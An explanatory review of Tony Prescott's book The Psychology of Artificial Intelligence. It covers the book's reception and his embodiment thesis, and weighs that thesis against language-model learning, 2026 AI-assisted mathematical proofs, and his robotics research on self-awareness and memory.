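# Tony Prescott's The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence

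## What is the book, and how was it received?

Tony Prescott's *The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Routledge in July 2024, is a short book for general readers about artificial intelligence (AI) and its relation to psychology. Prescott, Professor of Cognitive Robotics at the University of Sheffield, compares human and machine intelligence, explains how AI systems learn, and considers whether a machine could have some form of self-awareness. His best-publicised claim is that AI will match human intelligence only when engineers give it a brain-like design and a robot body.

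A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and converse. Prescott defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that is as flexible and general-purpose as human intelligence. *Embodiment* means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world, as a robot vacuum cleaner does to a small degree and a chatbot on a phone does not.

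### The author

Prescott came to AI from psychology. His University of Sheffield staff profile, *Professor Tony Prescott*, lists a first degree in psychology from Edinburgh, a master's in applied AI from Aberdeen and a Sheffield doctorate in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data. He co-founded and used to direct Sheffield Robotics, a research institute that spans the city's two universities. An older Robohub biography, *Tony Prescott*, gives his title as Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience and his main aim as understanding intelligence in animals and humans and using that understanding to build lifelike robots.

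Many of the robots resemble animals. Prescott and his collaborators built Scratchbot and Shrewbot, which have artificial whiskers, to study how mammals explore by touch. MiRo-e is a companion robot that resembles a small pet. The University of Sheffield's *Understanding how robots could fit into the social fabric of human society* describes a 2024 prototype in which Prescott's colleagues connected MiRo-e to language models and perception software so that people could talk to it. Prescott has also worked on a memory system that would let iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, keep a record of its own past.

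These machines are useful as companions or demonstrations, but they are also experiments. A researcher can write a theory of how part of the brain works as a program, use it to control a robot and watch what the robot does. If the robot cannot do what the animal does easily, the theory is wrong or incomplete. Success is weaker evidence, since it shows only that a brain could work that way. Prescott and his colleagues used this method to study the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that, on their account, select one action from the many an animal might take. They modelled the selection process and tested the model on a robot performing a survival task. Other papers on his list cover the brainstem, spatial memory, how rats tell textures apart with their whiskers and, more recently, a robot "sense of self".

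Prescott, who argues in the book that AI needs a brain-like design and a body, has spent his career giving robots brain-like designs. He has also co-founded two robotics companies, one for educational and assistive machines and one for software that makes robots easier to program. He therefore had reasons for his conclusion well before ChatGPT appeared, and he has a professional and commercial stake in its being true, though none of this counts against it.

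### What the book covers

Routledge publishes the book in *The Psychology of Everything*, a series of short books in which specialists write for the public and try to dispel popular myths. Other volumes cover attachment, running, vaccination and the teenage brain. The British bookseller Karnac lists Prescott's book at 134 pages, and the last chapter ends on page 123.

Prescott opens with a definition of AI from John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field: "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". McCarthy added that this work is related to using computers to understand human intelligence, but that AI need not confine itself to methods found in biology. If McCarthy is right, an engineer can build an intelligent machine without knowing how people think. Prescott uses the term *alien AI* for AI that does not copy the way natural intelligence works. Deep Blue, the IBM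 computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, would be a fair example.

In the introduction, Prescott uses "alien" only as a description. He does not argue there that alien AI must fall short of human intelligence, and McCarthy's definition certainly does not imply it. That stronger claim needs a further premise, that some of what human minds do depends on how brains are organised, so a machine organised differently could not do it. Much of the dispute over Prescott's case is about that premise.

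Prescott describes psychology and AI as drawing on each other. Some psychologists use AI methods to create and test theories of human intelligence, as Prescott does with his robots. AI researchers borrow ideas from psychology and from neuroscience, the study of brains and nervous systems. Neural networks are the obvious example. Psychology's second role is to study how people respond to AI. Researchers in human-machine interaction and user experience study how people get on with the AI systems they now live among. Others study attitudes and fears, including fears about the *singularity*, the supposed point at which AI becomes superintelligent, with disputed consequences for humanity.

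The book has seven chapters, the first of which is a three-page introduction. In chapter 2, Prescott discusses the nature of intelligence and whether it is one thing or many. Chapter 3 compares brains and computers, because AI research is based on the assumption that the two are alike in important ways. Chapter 4 covers the building blocks of intelligent systems, such as reasoning, control, search and optimisation, and unsolved problems that include the role of emotion in decisions. Chapter 5 is about neural networks and how researchers are developing the latest "deep" ones, which have many layers of units, to handle hard problems such as language. Chapter 6 discusses AGI, the current limitations of AI, whether robot bodies would help AI to understand the world better, and the new theories of human intelligence that predictive AI has prompted. Chapter 7 is about living alongside AI, covering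 attitudes, relationships, bias and error in algorithms, and the long-term future.

The book gives much more space to explaining how AI works than to its risks. The chapter on neural networks is the longest, at 25 pages, and the one on AGI has 20. Chapter 7 has only 11 pages, covering topics from people's feelings about robots to the prospect of machines that surpass them.

The list of further reading has eight entries, most of them suitable for a newcomer. They include Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stephen Wolfram's short book on how ChatGPT works. Howard Gardner, in *Multiple Intelligences*, and Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Mismeasure of Man*, both attack the idea that a single number can capture a person's intelligence. In *Supersizing the Mind*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that thinking extends beyond the brain into the body and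 its surroundings. The most technical entry is a 2015 survey of deep learning by three of its pioneers, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Prescott's own entry, written with Julie Robillard, is on the benefits and risks of relationships between people and robots.

### When he wrote it

Tony Prescott's *The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* came out in July 2024, although the year on its copyright page is 2025. The Dutch bookshop Riemer dates the paperback to 2 July 2024, and the University of Sheffield announced the launch in its robotics news on 4 July. Prescott probably wrote most of the book in 2023, since the newest item on his reading list is from that year and the Library of Congress data printed in the book are dated 23 January 2024. Libraries prepare such data before printing, from what a publisher sends them, so he could still have changed passages in proof that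 spring.

When the book was catalogued, ChatGPT had been public for little more than a year. Readers now measure the book against the AI systems of late 2026, which came almost three years later. When Prescott writes of AI's "current limitations", he means those of 2023 or early 2024.

The gap in time affects some of his claims more than others. A remark about what the LLMs of 2023 could not do may no longer be true of current ones, and it would be unfair to hold that against him. But a claim about what no machine can do without a body, or without a brain-like design, also covers later systems, and these are a better test of it than any that existed when he wrote.

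### Reviews, press and the Polish edition

The book has received little critical attention. The only signed review that is easy to find is *Enlightening, and slightly alarming* (Zhong, 2024), which appeared on 12 November 2024 in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Prescott is a fellow of the society. Zilong Zhong was a doctoral candidate at a foreign-languages institute in Beijing, and he wrote as an interested user of AI, not as a specialist in robotics or machine learning.

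Zhong's five-paragraph review is warm throughout. He praises the depth and clarity of the writing, the links between theory and everyday applications, and what he sees as a balance between AI's promise and its dangers. The discussion of ethics stayed with him most, especially how bias gets into algorithms and how biased decisions can then entrench social inequality. He came away wanting to rethink his own views on technology. The review is useful as a report of what a general reader may get from the book, but it is little help as an assessment because Zhong tests none of the arguments. He mentions self-awareness and machines that might surpass people, but not whether Prescott's reasons for his views are good. He leaves out robot bodies and LLMs, and doesn't make clear that Prescott has a distinctive thesis about how AI could reach human-level intelligence.

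Press coverage, which had the opposite emphasis, drew on a statement from Prescott's employer, the University of Sheffield, titled *Put ChatGPT in C-3PO to make AI as intelligent as humans*, after the *Star Wars* robot. The statement presents the book as an argument for linking several specialised AIs into one larger system, modelled on the human brain, and putting that system in a robot. It quotes Prescott as saying emphatically that recent systems such as ChatGPT lack "real intelligence like we have as humans" and that the only route to scientific discovery is a brain-like one. His introduction to the book is far more tentative, and leaves the question of whether robot bodies would improve an AI's understanding to chapter 6. The book may answer that question firmly later, but the boldest wording comes from the press statement, and it is safer to credit it to the statement than to the book.

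The Indian newspaper The Statesman published a close rewrite of the university's text, with Prescott's quotations intact and no outside comment. It mistakenly described the book as being about how AIs already have an architecture similar to the human brain, whereas the university had written that AIs need one to match human intelligence. The error makes Prescott's criticism of present-day AI read as praise.

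Fox News' *Artificial intelligence won't likely reach human-like levels without key component, study finds* covers a 2023 paper by Prescott and his Sheffield colleague Stuart Wilson, though it can easily be mistaken for a response to the book. The paper argues, much as the book does, that systems like ChatGPT are an exciting advance but are unlikely to think fully like a human brain if developers keep designing them by the same methods. The thesis was therefore in the news before the book was, which may be one reason the book did not attract much attention.

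Scholars seem to have written little about Prescott's book so far. The university's repository marks it as refereed, so someone presumably assessed it before publication, but no extended discussion of it in a journal has been found. This is common for an introductory paperback. Specialists who disagree with Prescott can respond to his research papers, where his claims are more exact.

The most informative companion to Prescott's *The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is Paulina Szymańska's preface to the Polish translation. Lodz University Press published the translation, by Katarzyna Piszczek, on 27 May 2025. Szymańska was its scholarly consultant, so she is hardly an independent critic, and she recommends the book without reservation. But she had read it closely, and she gives details that Zhong does not. She reports that Prescott explains how a machine can learn to recognise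 letters, and that he traces the path from recurrent networks, an earlier design that keeps a kind of running memory of recent input, to LLMs. She also confirms that the argument about bodies appears in the book itself, not just in its publicity. By her account, Prescott holds that AI able to combine text, images and sound needs to be extended further by being embodied in a robot.

In her preface, Szymańska describes "strong (general)" AI as having wide knowledge, consciousness and an understanding of the world around it, and says these hopes belong, for now, to the realm of dreams. The Polish title of chapter 6 also uses "strong" where the English has "general". But Prescott's own definition of AGI, in both languages, requires only that it be flexible and general-purpose, not that it be conscious, so a machine could conceivably meet his definition but not hers.

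## What does Prescott say language models can do, and what do they lack?

Comparing people with machines is difficult partly because psychologists do not agree on what intelligence is, a question Prescott takes up in chapter 2. If intelligence is one general ability, a single test could in principle rank people and machines together. If it is a set of separate abilities, a machine can be much better than people at some and very poor at others, and "as intelligent as a person" has no simple meaning. In her preface to the Polish edition of Prescott's book, Szymańska points out that engineers who want to imitate human intelligence therefore have to choose which account of it to imitate.

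Prescott describes AI's founding assumption as the idea that computers resemble brains, but neural networks resemble brains only loosely. The philosopher Rothschild (2026) notes in *The New Associationism* that brains and networks both do many things in parallel, and that some image-recognition networks are structured like the mammalian visual cortex. But networks learn by procedures that have no known counterpart in biology, and they fail in ways that people do not.

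Prescott considers the role of emotion in decisions one of the unsolved problems. An engineer can give a machine a score to maximise, and the score ranks outcomes as better or worse, much as feelings seem to do in people. It is harder to say whether feelings contribute anything to a decision that a score could not.

### How a language model learns

A new network starts with random connection strengths, so its first outputs are useless. In each training cycle, the network takes an input and produces an output, and a program measures how far the output is from the correct answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and the program adjusts each connection's strength slightly to reduce that error.

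The correct answer for a photograph might be a label such as "cat", which a person has to supply, but for text it is the next word, which is already on the page. Rothschild thinks the importance of recasting tasks in this way is underrated. He argues that faster hardware and larger datasets would have achieved little if researchers had not seen that language, image generation and game-playing could all become problems of correcting errors.

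The details for LLMs come from Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into three tokens. GPT-3 treats 940 as one token and 941 as two, which partly explains why LLMs of that period were bad at arithmetic. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. A mechanism called self-attention then weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one, which lets the model connect "it" to the right noun several words back. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.

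In an invented example of one training step, the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "The kettle is on the". The model gives "table" a probability of 0.5, "moon" 0.3 and "stove" 0.2, and the next word is "stove". The right word should have had a probability of 1 and the others 0, so the errors are +0.8 for "stove", −0.5 for "table" and −0.3 for "moon". Each error is then added to that word's score. The formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives new probabilities of about 0.46 for "stove", 0.31 for "table" and 0.23 for "moon". Training a real model changes the scores indirectly, by making much smaller adjustments to the billions of connections that produce them, over billions of steps.

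This procedure does not favour truth or good manners. Developers add these afterwards, at least in part, by asking people to rank the model's answers, training a second model to predict the rankings, and using the second model's scores as feedback for the first. The first model's connections then stay fixed while people use it, but it can still pick up a task from the prompt. For example, given a few English sentences with French translations, it will translate the next one.

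### The claims of July 2024

Prescott's best-known claims about such systems appear in the University of Sheffield's statement. The university paraphrases him as saying that present AIs are mainly good at one thing, and that LLMs understand how words relate to each other but not how they relate to the world. Prescott himself says that scientific discovery and "aspects of creativity and imagination" will remain out of reach until AI has a *cognitive architecture* like the brain's, meaning the overall plan by which the parts of a mind, such as perception, memory and action, are connected.

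The claim that an AI is good at only one thing was already doubtful for LLMs when the university published it. Its examples are AIs that produce text, images or video, but producing text involves many tasks. Millière and Buckner list translation, summary, fiction, computer code, puzzles and mathematics among the things LLMs did in 2023, and GPT-4 could take images as input. GPT-4 was not specialised in the way a chess program is. A better version of the claim, that LLMs are much stronger in some areas than in others, is still plausible. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes seriously the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and yet struggle to plan a wedding.

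### Do they know what words mean?

*Grounding* is the link between words and the things in the world they stand for. Stevan Harnad posed the grounding problem in 1990 for programs that manipulated symbols according to hand-written rules. Such a program has rules for using the word "hammer", but nothing in it connects the word to actual hammers, so people reading the output have to make that connection themselves. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument against language models in 2020. They argue that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it is given, because it has access only to the form of language and not to the intentions people use it to express.

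Millière and Buckner divide competence with meaning into two parts. Inferential competence covers definitions, synonyms, paraphrases and what follows from what. Referential competence is the ability to connect words with things, as when someone recognises a chair or fetches a hammer on request. The university in effect says that LLMs have inferential competence but lack referential competence. This is more careful than saying that they understand nothing, and it is defensible for a model trained only on text.

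The university's reason is much weaker. It says that LLMs do not understand meaning but produce text "based on maths and processing". Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain cannot think because it is only neurons firing. The university's statement does not explain why mathematics of this sort could never amount to understanding, as the argument requires.

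Text also contains more information about the world than the grounding argument implies. Jacob Andreas has argued that the most efficient way to predict a text is often to represent whatever produced it. A system that has to continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 does better if it has learned the rule for primes than if it has memorized the string. A system that has to continue thousands of descriptions of falling cups may similarly do better if it represents how cups fall. The best evidence that Millière and Buckner cite comes from small models that were trained only on the moves of board games and came to represent hidden features of the game. They also describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to write new text-based games about everyday tasks. Of its programs, 28% ran at the first attempt and 57% ran once it could use error messages to correct them. Millière and Buckner call this result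 "very tentative evidence" of a model of how objects interact.

None of this amounts to reference. One reply is that people can also refer to things they have had no direct contact with. Someone who has never seen a tiger can still refer to tigers because other people in her community can identify them, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that LLMs may borrow reference from human speakers in the same way. But under Hilary Putnam's theory, which this argument draws on, speakers must intend to mean the same kind of thing as everyone else, and it is disputed whether LLMs intend anything.

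The university suggested connecting LLMs to other AIs, such as ones that handle images. A model that takes images as well as text, as GPT-4 could, has at least some of the contact with things that the grounding argument requires. If Prescott is right that AI also needs a body, we would expect many of these models' mistakes to still be in perception, where they have to match words to things.

### How much they need in order to learn

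The amount of data that LLMs need is better evidence that they do not learn as people do. Google trained PaLM 2, its 2023 model, on 3.6 trillion tokens, which is orders of magnitude more language than any child hears. Children start to speak at about 12 months, and from about 18 months they often learn up to ten new words a day. *From neural matter to rapid symbolic learning* (Tomasello, 2025) reviews research on how they do this. In a 1978 experiment, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett showed children a blue tray and an olive one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". The children worked out from that one request that "chromium" meant the olive colour. But standard networks need thousands of learning events to form a stable representation.

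The contrast between children and LLMs is a little less stark than it looks. Two-year-olds who heard eight new words in one session chose the right objects at the time but remembered few of the words five minutes later. A child who learns a word at once has also already spent a year or more watching, handling things and babbling. If that counts as training, the fair comparison is with an LLM that has finished its own training, which can often use a new term after one example in the prompt. The child may keep the word, however, whereas the model's connections have not changed. Researchers have also begun to train models on less data. In the BabyLM challenge, they trained small models on a modest amount of text, including speech to children, and on a standard grammar test the winners beat models trained on trillions of words.

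Tomasello further reports that his brain-like networks also need many repetitions to learn a word, an uncomfortable result for Prescott. Tomasello and his colleagues build networks that copy 12 areas of the human cortex and their connections. He criticises backpropagation as biologically implausible, and his networks instead learn by strengthening links between units that are active together, which is a well-established mechanism in biology. Fast learning may still turn out to require a brain-like design, but the design of these networks was not enough to produce it.

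### Discovery

The claim about scientific discovery has held up worst. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude models of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) explains it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to n never differs by much more than the square root of n from what one would expect if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. His title mocks "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for LLMs as systems that string words together without any grasp of meaning.

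Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but no paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, and that it proved that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof.

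Earlier that month a startup, Physical Superintelligence, announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, obtained with an internal Claude model. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, explains that a quantum computer can need exponentially fewer reads of its input than a classical computer only if the input has some structure. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the theorem covers only yes-or-no questions about random inputs and does not affect other quantum speed-ups.

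Prescott was not alone in underestimating AI's capacity for discovery. Williams reports that the eminent mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But Prescott also said that AI would not make discoveries until engineers gave it a brain-like architecture, and Claude is a language model with no body and no copy of the brain's layout.

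Prescott's position suggests several defences, though he has not made them himself. He could say that a person made the discovery. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's own account, as reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), partly supports this. He steered the search from a simpler setting to a harder one, but Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the defence does not cover the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most of those came from a single prompt.

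Prescott could also say that mathematics is a special case. Marcus stresses that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing like them. This is a good point about whether other fields will see similar success. It would defend Prescott's claim if "scientific discovery" meant only the empirical sciences, where researchers must choose experiments and interpret messy results.

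Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured something close to that. They gave models eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI researchers work on, and compared how much computing each model's experiments used with what the best human expert needed to reach the same score. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (margin of error 1.7 to 5 months), compared with about every 14 months before that. All eight tasks come from one field and their experiments run on computers, so the results may not hold for science in general. The models also did not have to pick a problem worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste and which may prove harder.

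Prescott's claim that language models lack "aspects of creativity and imagination" is too vague to test without saying which aspects, but one of the October results is at least some evidence against it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years. She found the paper horribly written, but said that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness".

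### Equal performance and human-like working

Moshkovitz's phrase happens to be close to Prescott's own term, alien AI, and it points to an ambiguity in what Prescott said in July 2024. His statement that ChatGPT "isn't real intelligence like we have as humans" is most naturally read as a claim about how the system works, while his statement that discovery will remain beyond AI is about what it can achieve. These claims are separate, because a machine could equal people at a task by quite different means, as aeroplanes fly without flapping, or work much as people do and perform badly.

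The claim about how language models work is much stronger, and there is a respectable philosophical case for caring about what happens inside them. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in a huge prepared list. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, however well it conversed. LLMs can memorise a great deal, so it was fair to worry that they work the same way, but they cannot look up an answer that nobody has yet written down.

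De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share, follow and learn from, and that 17 million lines of code with no explanation are not. Aaronson, who bet on the day of its release that the Riemann proof would stand, agrees that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. Millière and Buckner anticipated part of this criticism in 2024. They wrote that human knowledge accumulates because people can both find solutions and explain what is new in them, and they suspected that both abilities might be beyond the LLM designs of the time. Finding solutions turned out not to be. The record on explaining them is mixed, since experts have already understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and four of them have written an exposition of it.

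A defender of Prescott could say that he meant only to make a claim about how language models work. The evidence on data supports that claim, but the claim does not justify his word "until". If a system so unlike a brain can prove the Riemann hypothesis, being unlike a brain does not by itself rule out an ability, so Prescott needs a separate argument for each ability he thinks depends on the brain's plan. Permanently learning a word after hearing it once is a more promising candidate than discovery.

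## Why does Prescott think a human-like mind needs a body and a memory?

Prescott makes his most detailed case for copying the brain's design in *Understanding brain functional architecture through robotics* (2023), a review he wrote with Stuart Wilson and published a year before the book. The review starts from the fact that brains control bodies. A brain has to turn signals from the senses into movement quickly enough to be useful, so a theory of any part of the brain must work within this loop from sensing to movement. Researchers can use robots to check whether it does. Salamandra Robotica, for example, swims and walks under the control of a model of the spinal cord's rhythm-generating networks.

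### A plan as old as fish

Prescott and Wilson describe the brain as a *layered architecture*. Circuits at every level connect sensing to movement, with fast, inflexible ones at the bottom and slower, more flexible ones at the top. An animal can lose the higher levels and keep much of what the lower ones do, but not the other way round. This differs from a strict chain of command, in which losing the top would stop everything below it. For example, a system at the front of the brain can direct the eyes, partly by adjusting the activity of the superior colliculus in the midbrain. But the colliculus can also direct them alone, and it continues to do so when the cortex is missing.

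The brain's basic plan is very old. Every class of vertebrate has the same major brain parts, and even jawless fish have a counterpart of the cortex. The basal ganglia sit between the parts that generate possible actions and the parts that carry them out, and they can block any voluntary movement. Prescott and Wilson compare this arrangement to an hourglass. The narrow middle has hardly changed, which allowed new senses, limbs and skills to evolve at either end.

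Evolution and development both shaped the plan. Evolution adds control mechanisms as opportunities arise, so an animal can end up with several partial solutions to one problem. Mammals, for example, regulate their temperature with several partly independent systems, which reach a balance by affecting each other through the body and its surroundings, without a central thermostat. In development, early systems can help later ones to learn, which Prescott and Wilson call *scaffolding*. For example, the colliculus of a newborn primate already contains simple filters that detect faces, and these give the cortex examples from which it learns to recognise individuals.

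Good evidence supports these claims about animals, and the review's conclusion is also about animals. Prescott and Wilson recommend a layered design with several kinds of component as the most promising way to understand the brain by building models of it. They do not discuss ChatGPT or language models. The press attributed remarks about ChatGPT to the paper, but they come from the University of Sheffield's accompanying announcement, *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition, unless connected to real world*. In it, the university says that AI without a body is unlikely to resemble real brain processing, however large its networks and datasets become.

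The announcement follows from the review only if a human-like mind needs the layered plan that human brains happen to have. The fact that all vertebrates share this plan is weaker support than it seems, because they inherited it from a common ancestor and so are closer to one case than to thousands. Octopuses solve problems with a nervous system laid out quite differently, though they also have bodies, so they don't count against the claim that a mind needs a body. Some advantages of layers, such as surviving damage, also matter more to an animal than to a program that its developers can copy and restart.

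A further doubt comes from an experiment in the review, in which Yamashita and Tani trained a network to reproduce sequences of movements, such as touching an object several times and then clapping. An experimenter had first guided a humanoid robot's arms through the movements. Some units in the network changed quickly and others slowly. After training, the fast units had a repeating pattern for each action, while the slow ones changed only when the robot went on to the next action. The network could still learn new sequences when the fast units' connections were fixed and only the slow units' connections were adjusted. Yamashita and Tani had chosen the two speeds, but the division between actions and sequences came from training. If training can produce other brain-like divisions as well, engineers may not have to copy the brain's plan in detail.

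### Several AIs in one robot

The book proposes a robot run by several linked AIs, an approach the University of Sheffield calls "robotic intelligence". This plan has a respectable precedent in neuroscience. In the late 1990s Kenji Doya suggested that the cerebellum learns by correcting errors, the basal ganglia learn from reward, and the cortex finds patterns in its input without being given answers or rewards. If Doya is right, the brain is a set of linked systems that learn in different ways, and an engineer could try to build a counterpart of each.

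But the links matter at least as much as the specialists, and the university's statement contains no explanation of what they should be. Its one example is connecting a language model to "vision AIs that produce art". An image generator has no more contact with the world than a language model has, so connecting the two would not achieve what Prescott wants without a camera and something to move. His research papers contain more detail, including working designs for the humanoid robots iCub and ARMAR. Even so, in a conference talk, *Brain-inspired Cognitive Architectures for Robotics*, Prescott (2025) counts the way the brain's layers coordinate perception and action "amongst the most challenging questions in science". Engineers cannot yet follow the advice to build AI like a brain very closely, because nobody knows the brain's full design.

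Some neuroscientists doubt that several principles are needed to explain the brain. According to Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, living things act and perceive so as to reduce errors in their predictions of what they will sense, and much of what the brain does may come from that one process, repeated at many levels. Prescott and Wilson accept that prediction is part of the explanation. But they object that the brains of mice and people, or of infants and adults, may all reduce prediction errors, so the principle does not explain how those brains differ. This is a good reason to want more than one principle in a theory of brains, but it does not show that a machine built on one principle must fall short of a human mind, because a theory can leave differences unexplained and still describe something that works.

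### The parts of a self

The university also says that AI needs self-awareness to match human intelligence. It gives no argument for this, but Prescott has written a good deal about what a machine's self might be. *Robot Self*, his encyclopedia entry, defines a robot's self as its capacity to sense, perceive and conceive of itself as a single distinct thing that has a location, lasts through time and can start and control its own actions. A robot could do everything in this definition, but whether it would feel anything is a separate question.

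In *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) treat the self as a group of processes that normally work together. Body ownership is the sense that this arm is mine, and agency is the sense that I moved it. These two make up the *minimal self*, which involves no awareness of a past or future. People also have a sense of persisting through time, an awareness that others are selves too, and a narrative through which they understand who they are.

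Prescott and his colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the parts of the self are separate. First, they can fail separately. Some patients with a disorder of body representation believe that one of their limbs belongs to someone else. Some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else controls their actions. Amnesia damages the sense of a personal past but leaves the core sense of self intact. Second, children acquire the parts at different ages. A newborn turns towards a touch on the cheek to feed, but not if the touch comes from its own hand, which suggests that some distinction between self and other is present at birth. Children develop a life story several years later.

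The narrative part is the most disputed. Schechtman (2026) reports in *Defending the narrative self* that philosophers have called the idea misleading and even dangerous. She thinks people become mature selves by learning to narrate their lives, because this gives them abilities they need to deal with others. If she is right, a robot would have to use its biography in its relations with people, not just store it.

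### Which arm is mine?

In *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez et al., 2026), Prescott and three colleagues tested an account of how the minimal self begins. They asked how an infant might learn which of the things it sees are parts of its own body. They simulated a humanoid robot lying on its back, with a ring of coloured boxes turning above it like the mobile over a cot. The robot moved its hands to random positions, as young babies wave their arms. A camera in its head recorded the scene, and other signals gave the position and speed of its 23 joints.

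A neural network had to compress all this information and then reconstruct it by two pathways. The world pathway had to reconstruct only the image. The self pathway had to reconstruct both the image and the joint signals from one compressed code, which favoured the parts of the image that moved with the joints. The network then blended the two pictures, pixel by pixel:

final pixel = m × self pixel + (1 − m) × world pixel

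For each pixel, the network calculates a value m between 0 and 1. If training succeeds, m is high for a pixel on the robot's hand and low for one on the mobile. The simulator recorded which pixels belonged to the body, but the researchers did not give the network this record and used it only to score the results.

The network learned to separate the body from the mobile. Once trained, it could pick out the body from the joint signals alone, or slightly less well from the camera alone. But when the researchers removed the joint signals from its training, it never learned to separate the two reliably. For this one skill, bodily experience made a large difference to what a model could learn from images. Prescott's argument about chatbots depends on whether such experience would also help a language model understand words, which Manneschi and colleagues did not test.

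A second layer learned to predict what the body would do next, given the movements the robot planned. It still classified close to 90% of pixels correctly when predicting 100 steps ahead, but its predictions of joint positions became less accurate after about 20 steps. Prediction errors matter for the sense of agency because, on a common account, people feel they caused a movement when its effects match what their brains predicted.

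The order of training also mattered, though less than Prescott's wider argument might suggest. When both pathways learned from the start, the world pathway reconstructed nearly the whole scene, including the body, so the self pathway had to start learning first. The two layers, however, could learn at the same time. The results were slightly more accurate when the researchers trained them together and let prediction errors adjust the whole network. Finishing the lower layer first, a more brain-like order of development, needed about 98% less arithmetic.

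The experiment has two other limits. The researchers supplied the categories of self and world when they built the two pathways, and they counted the joint signals as part of the self from the start, so the network only had to find the boundary in the image. The researchers also produced the effect with a simulated body, which is awkward for the claim that AI needs a robot.

### A robot with a past

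A minimal self lives in the present, and Prescott uses memory to explain how a mind gets beyond the present. Prescott, Camilleri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Memory and mental time travel in humans and social robots* that people use much the same brain systems to recall past events and to imagine future ones. A robot with this kind of memory could use past events to work out what might happen next, and it would have the material for a life story.

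Prescott thinks a human-like mind needs a particular kind of memory. In *Synthesizing the temporal self*, Prescott and Dominey (2024) distinguish remembering what happened, where and when, which many animals can do, from episodic memory, which is remembering an event as something that happened to oneself. Autobiographical memory also arranges such events along a timeline. Prescott and Dominey think a simple sense of oneself in time, the *persistent self*, appears between 18 and 24 months, when children begin to distinguish the present from the past. Two-year-olds can recall events from their own lives, and they use the past tense for things that are over. Psychologists have often held that a sense of oneself in time requires language and narrative, and so develops only at about the age of four.

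In one experiment they review, Mealier and colleagues gave an iCub robot a simple autobiographical memory. The robot watched an interaction, detected the events in it and stored each one as a starting state, an action and a resulting state. A person then told the story of what had happened, and the system matched each sentence to the events in its memory. It learned from these pairs to understand and produce such stories, and the robot could then give its own account of past events. The system could learn the pattern of a story from a single example, but the patterns were brittle. Pointeau and colleagues later made the robot's storytelling more flexible by training a system on regularities in how people describe actions.

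Memory in other robots is still limited. Bärmann and colleagues gave the humanoid ARMAR III a memory that it could use to answer spoken questions about past events, but its answers got worse as the number of stored events grew. In an experiment by Prescott's own group, iCub learned to recall which person had performed which action, but the model did not represent how these events related to the robot itself. By Prescott and Dominey's definitions, this is closer to an animal's memory of what happened and where than to a memory of one's own past. They acknowledge that no one has yet specifically modelled the persistence of the self in a robot.

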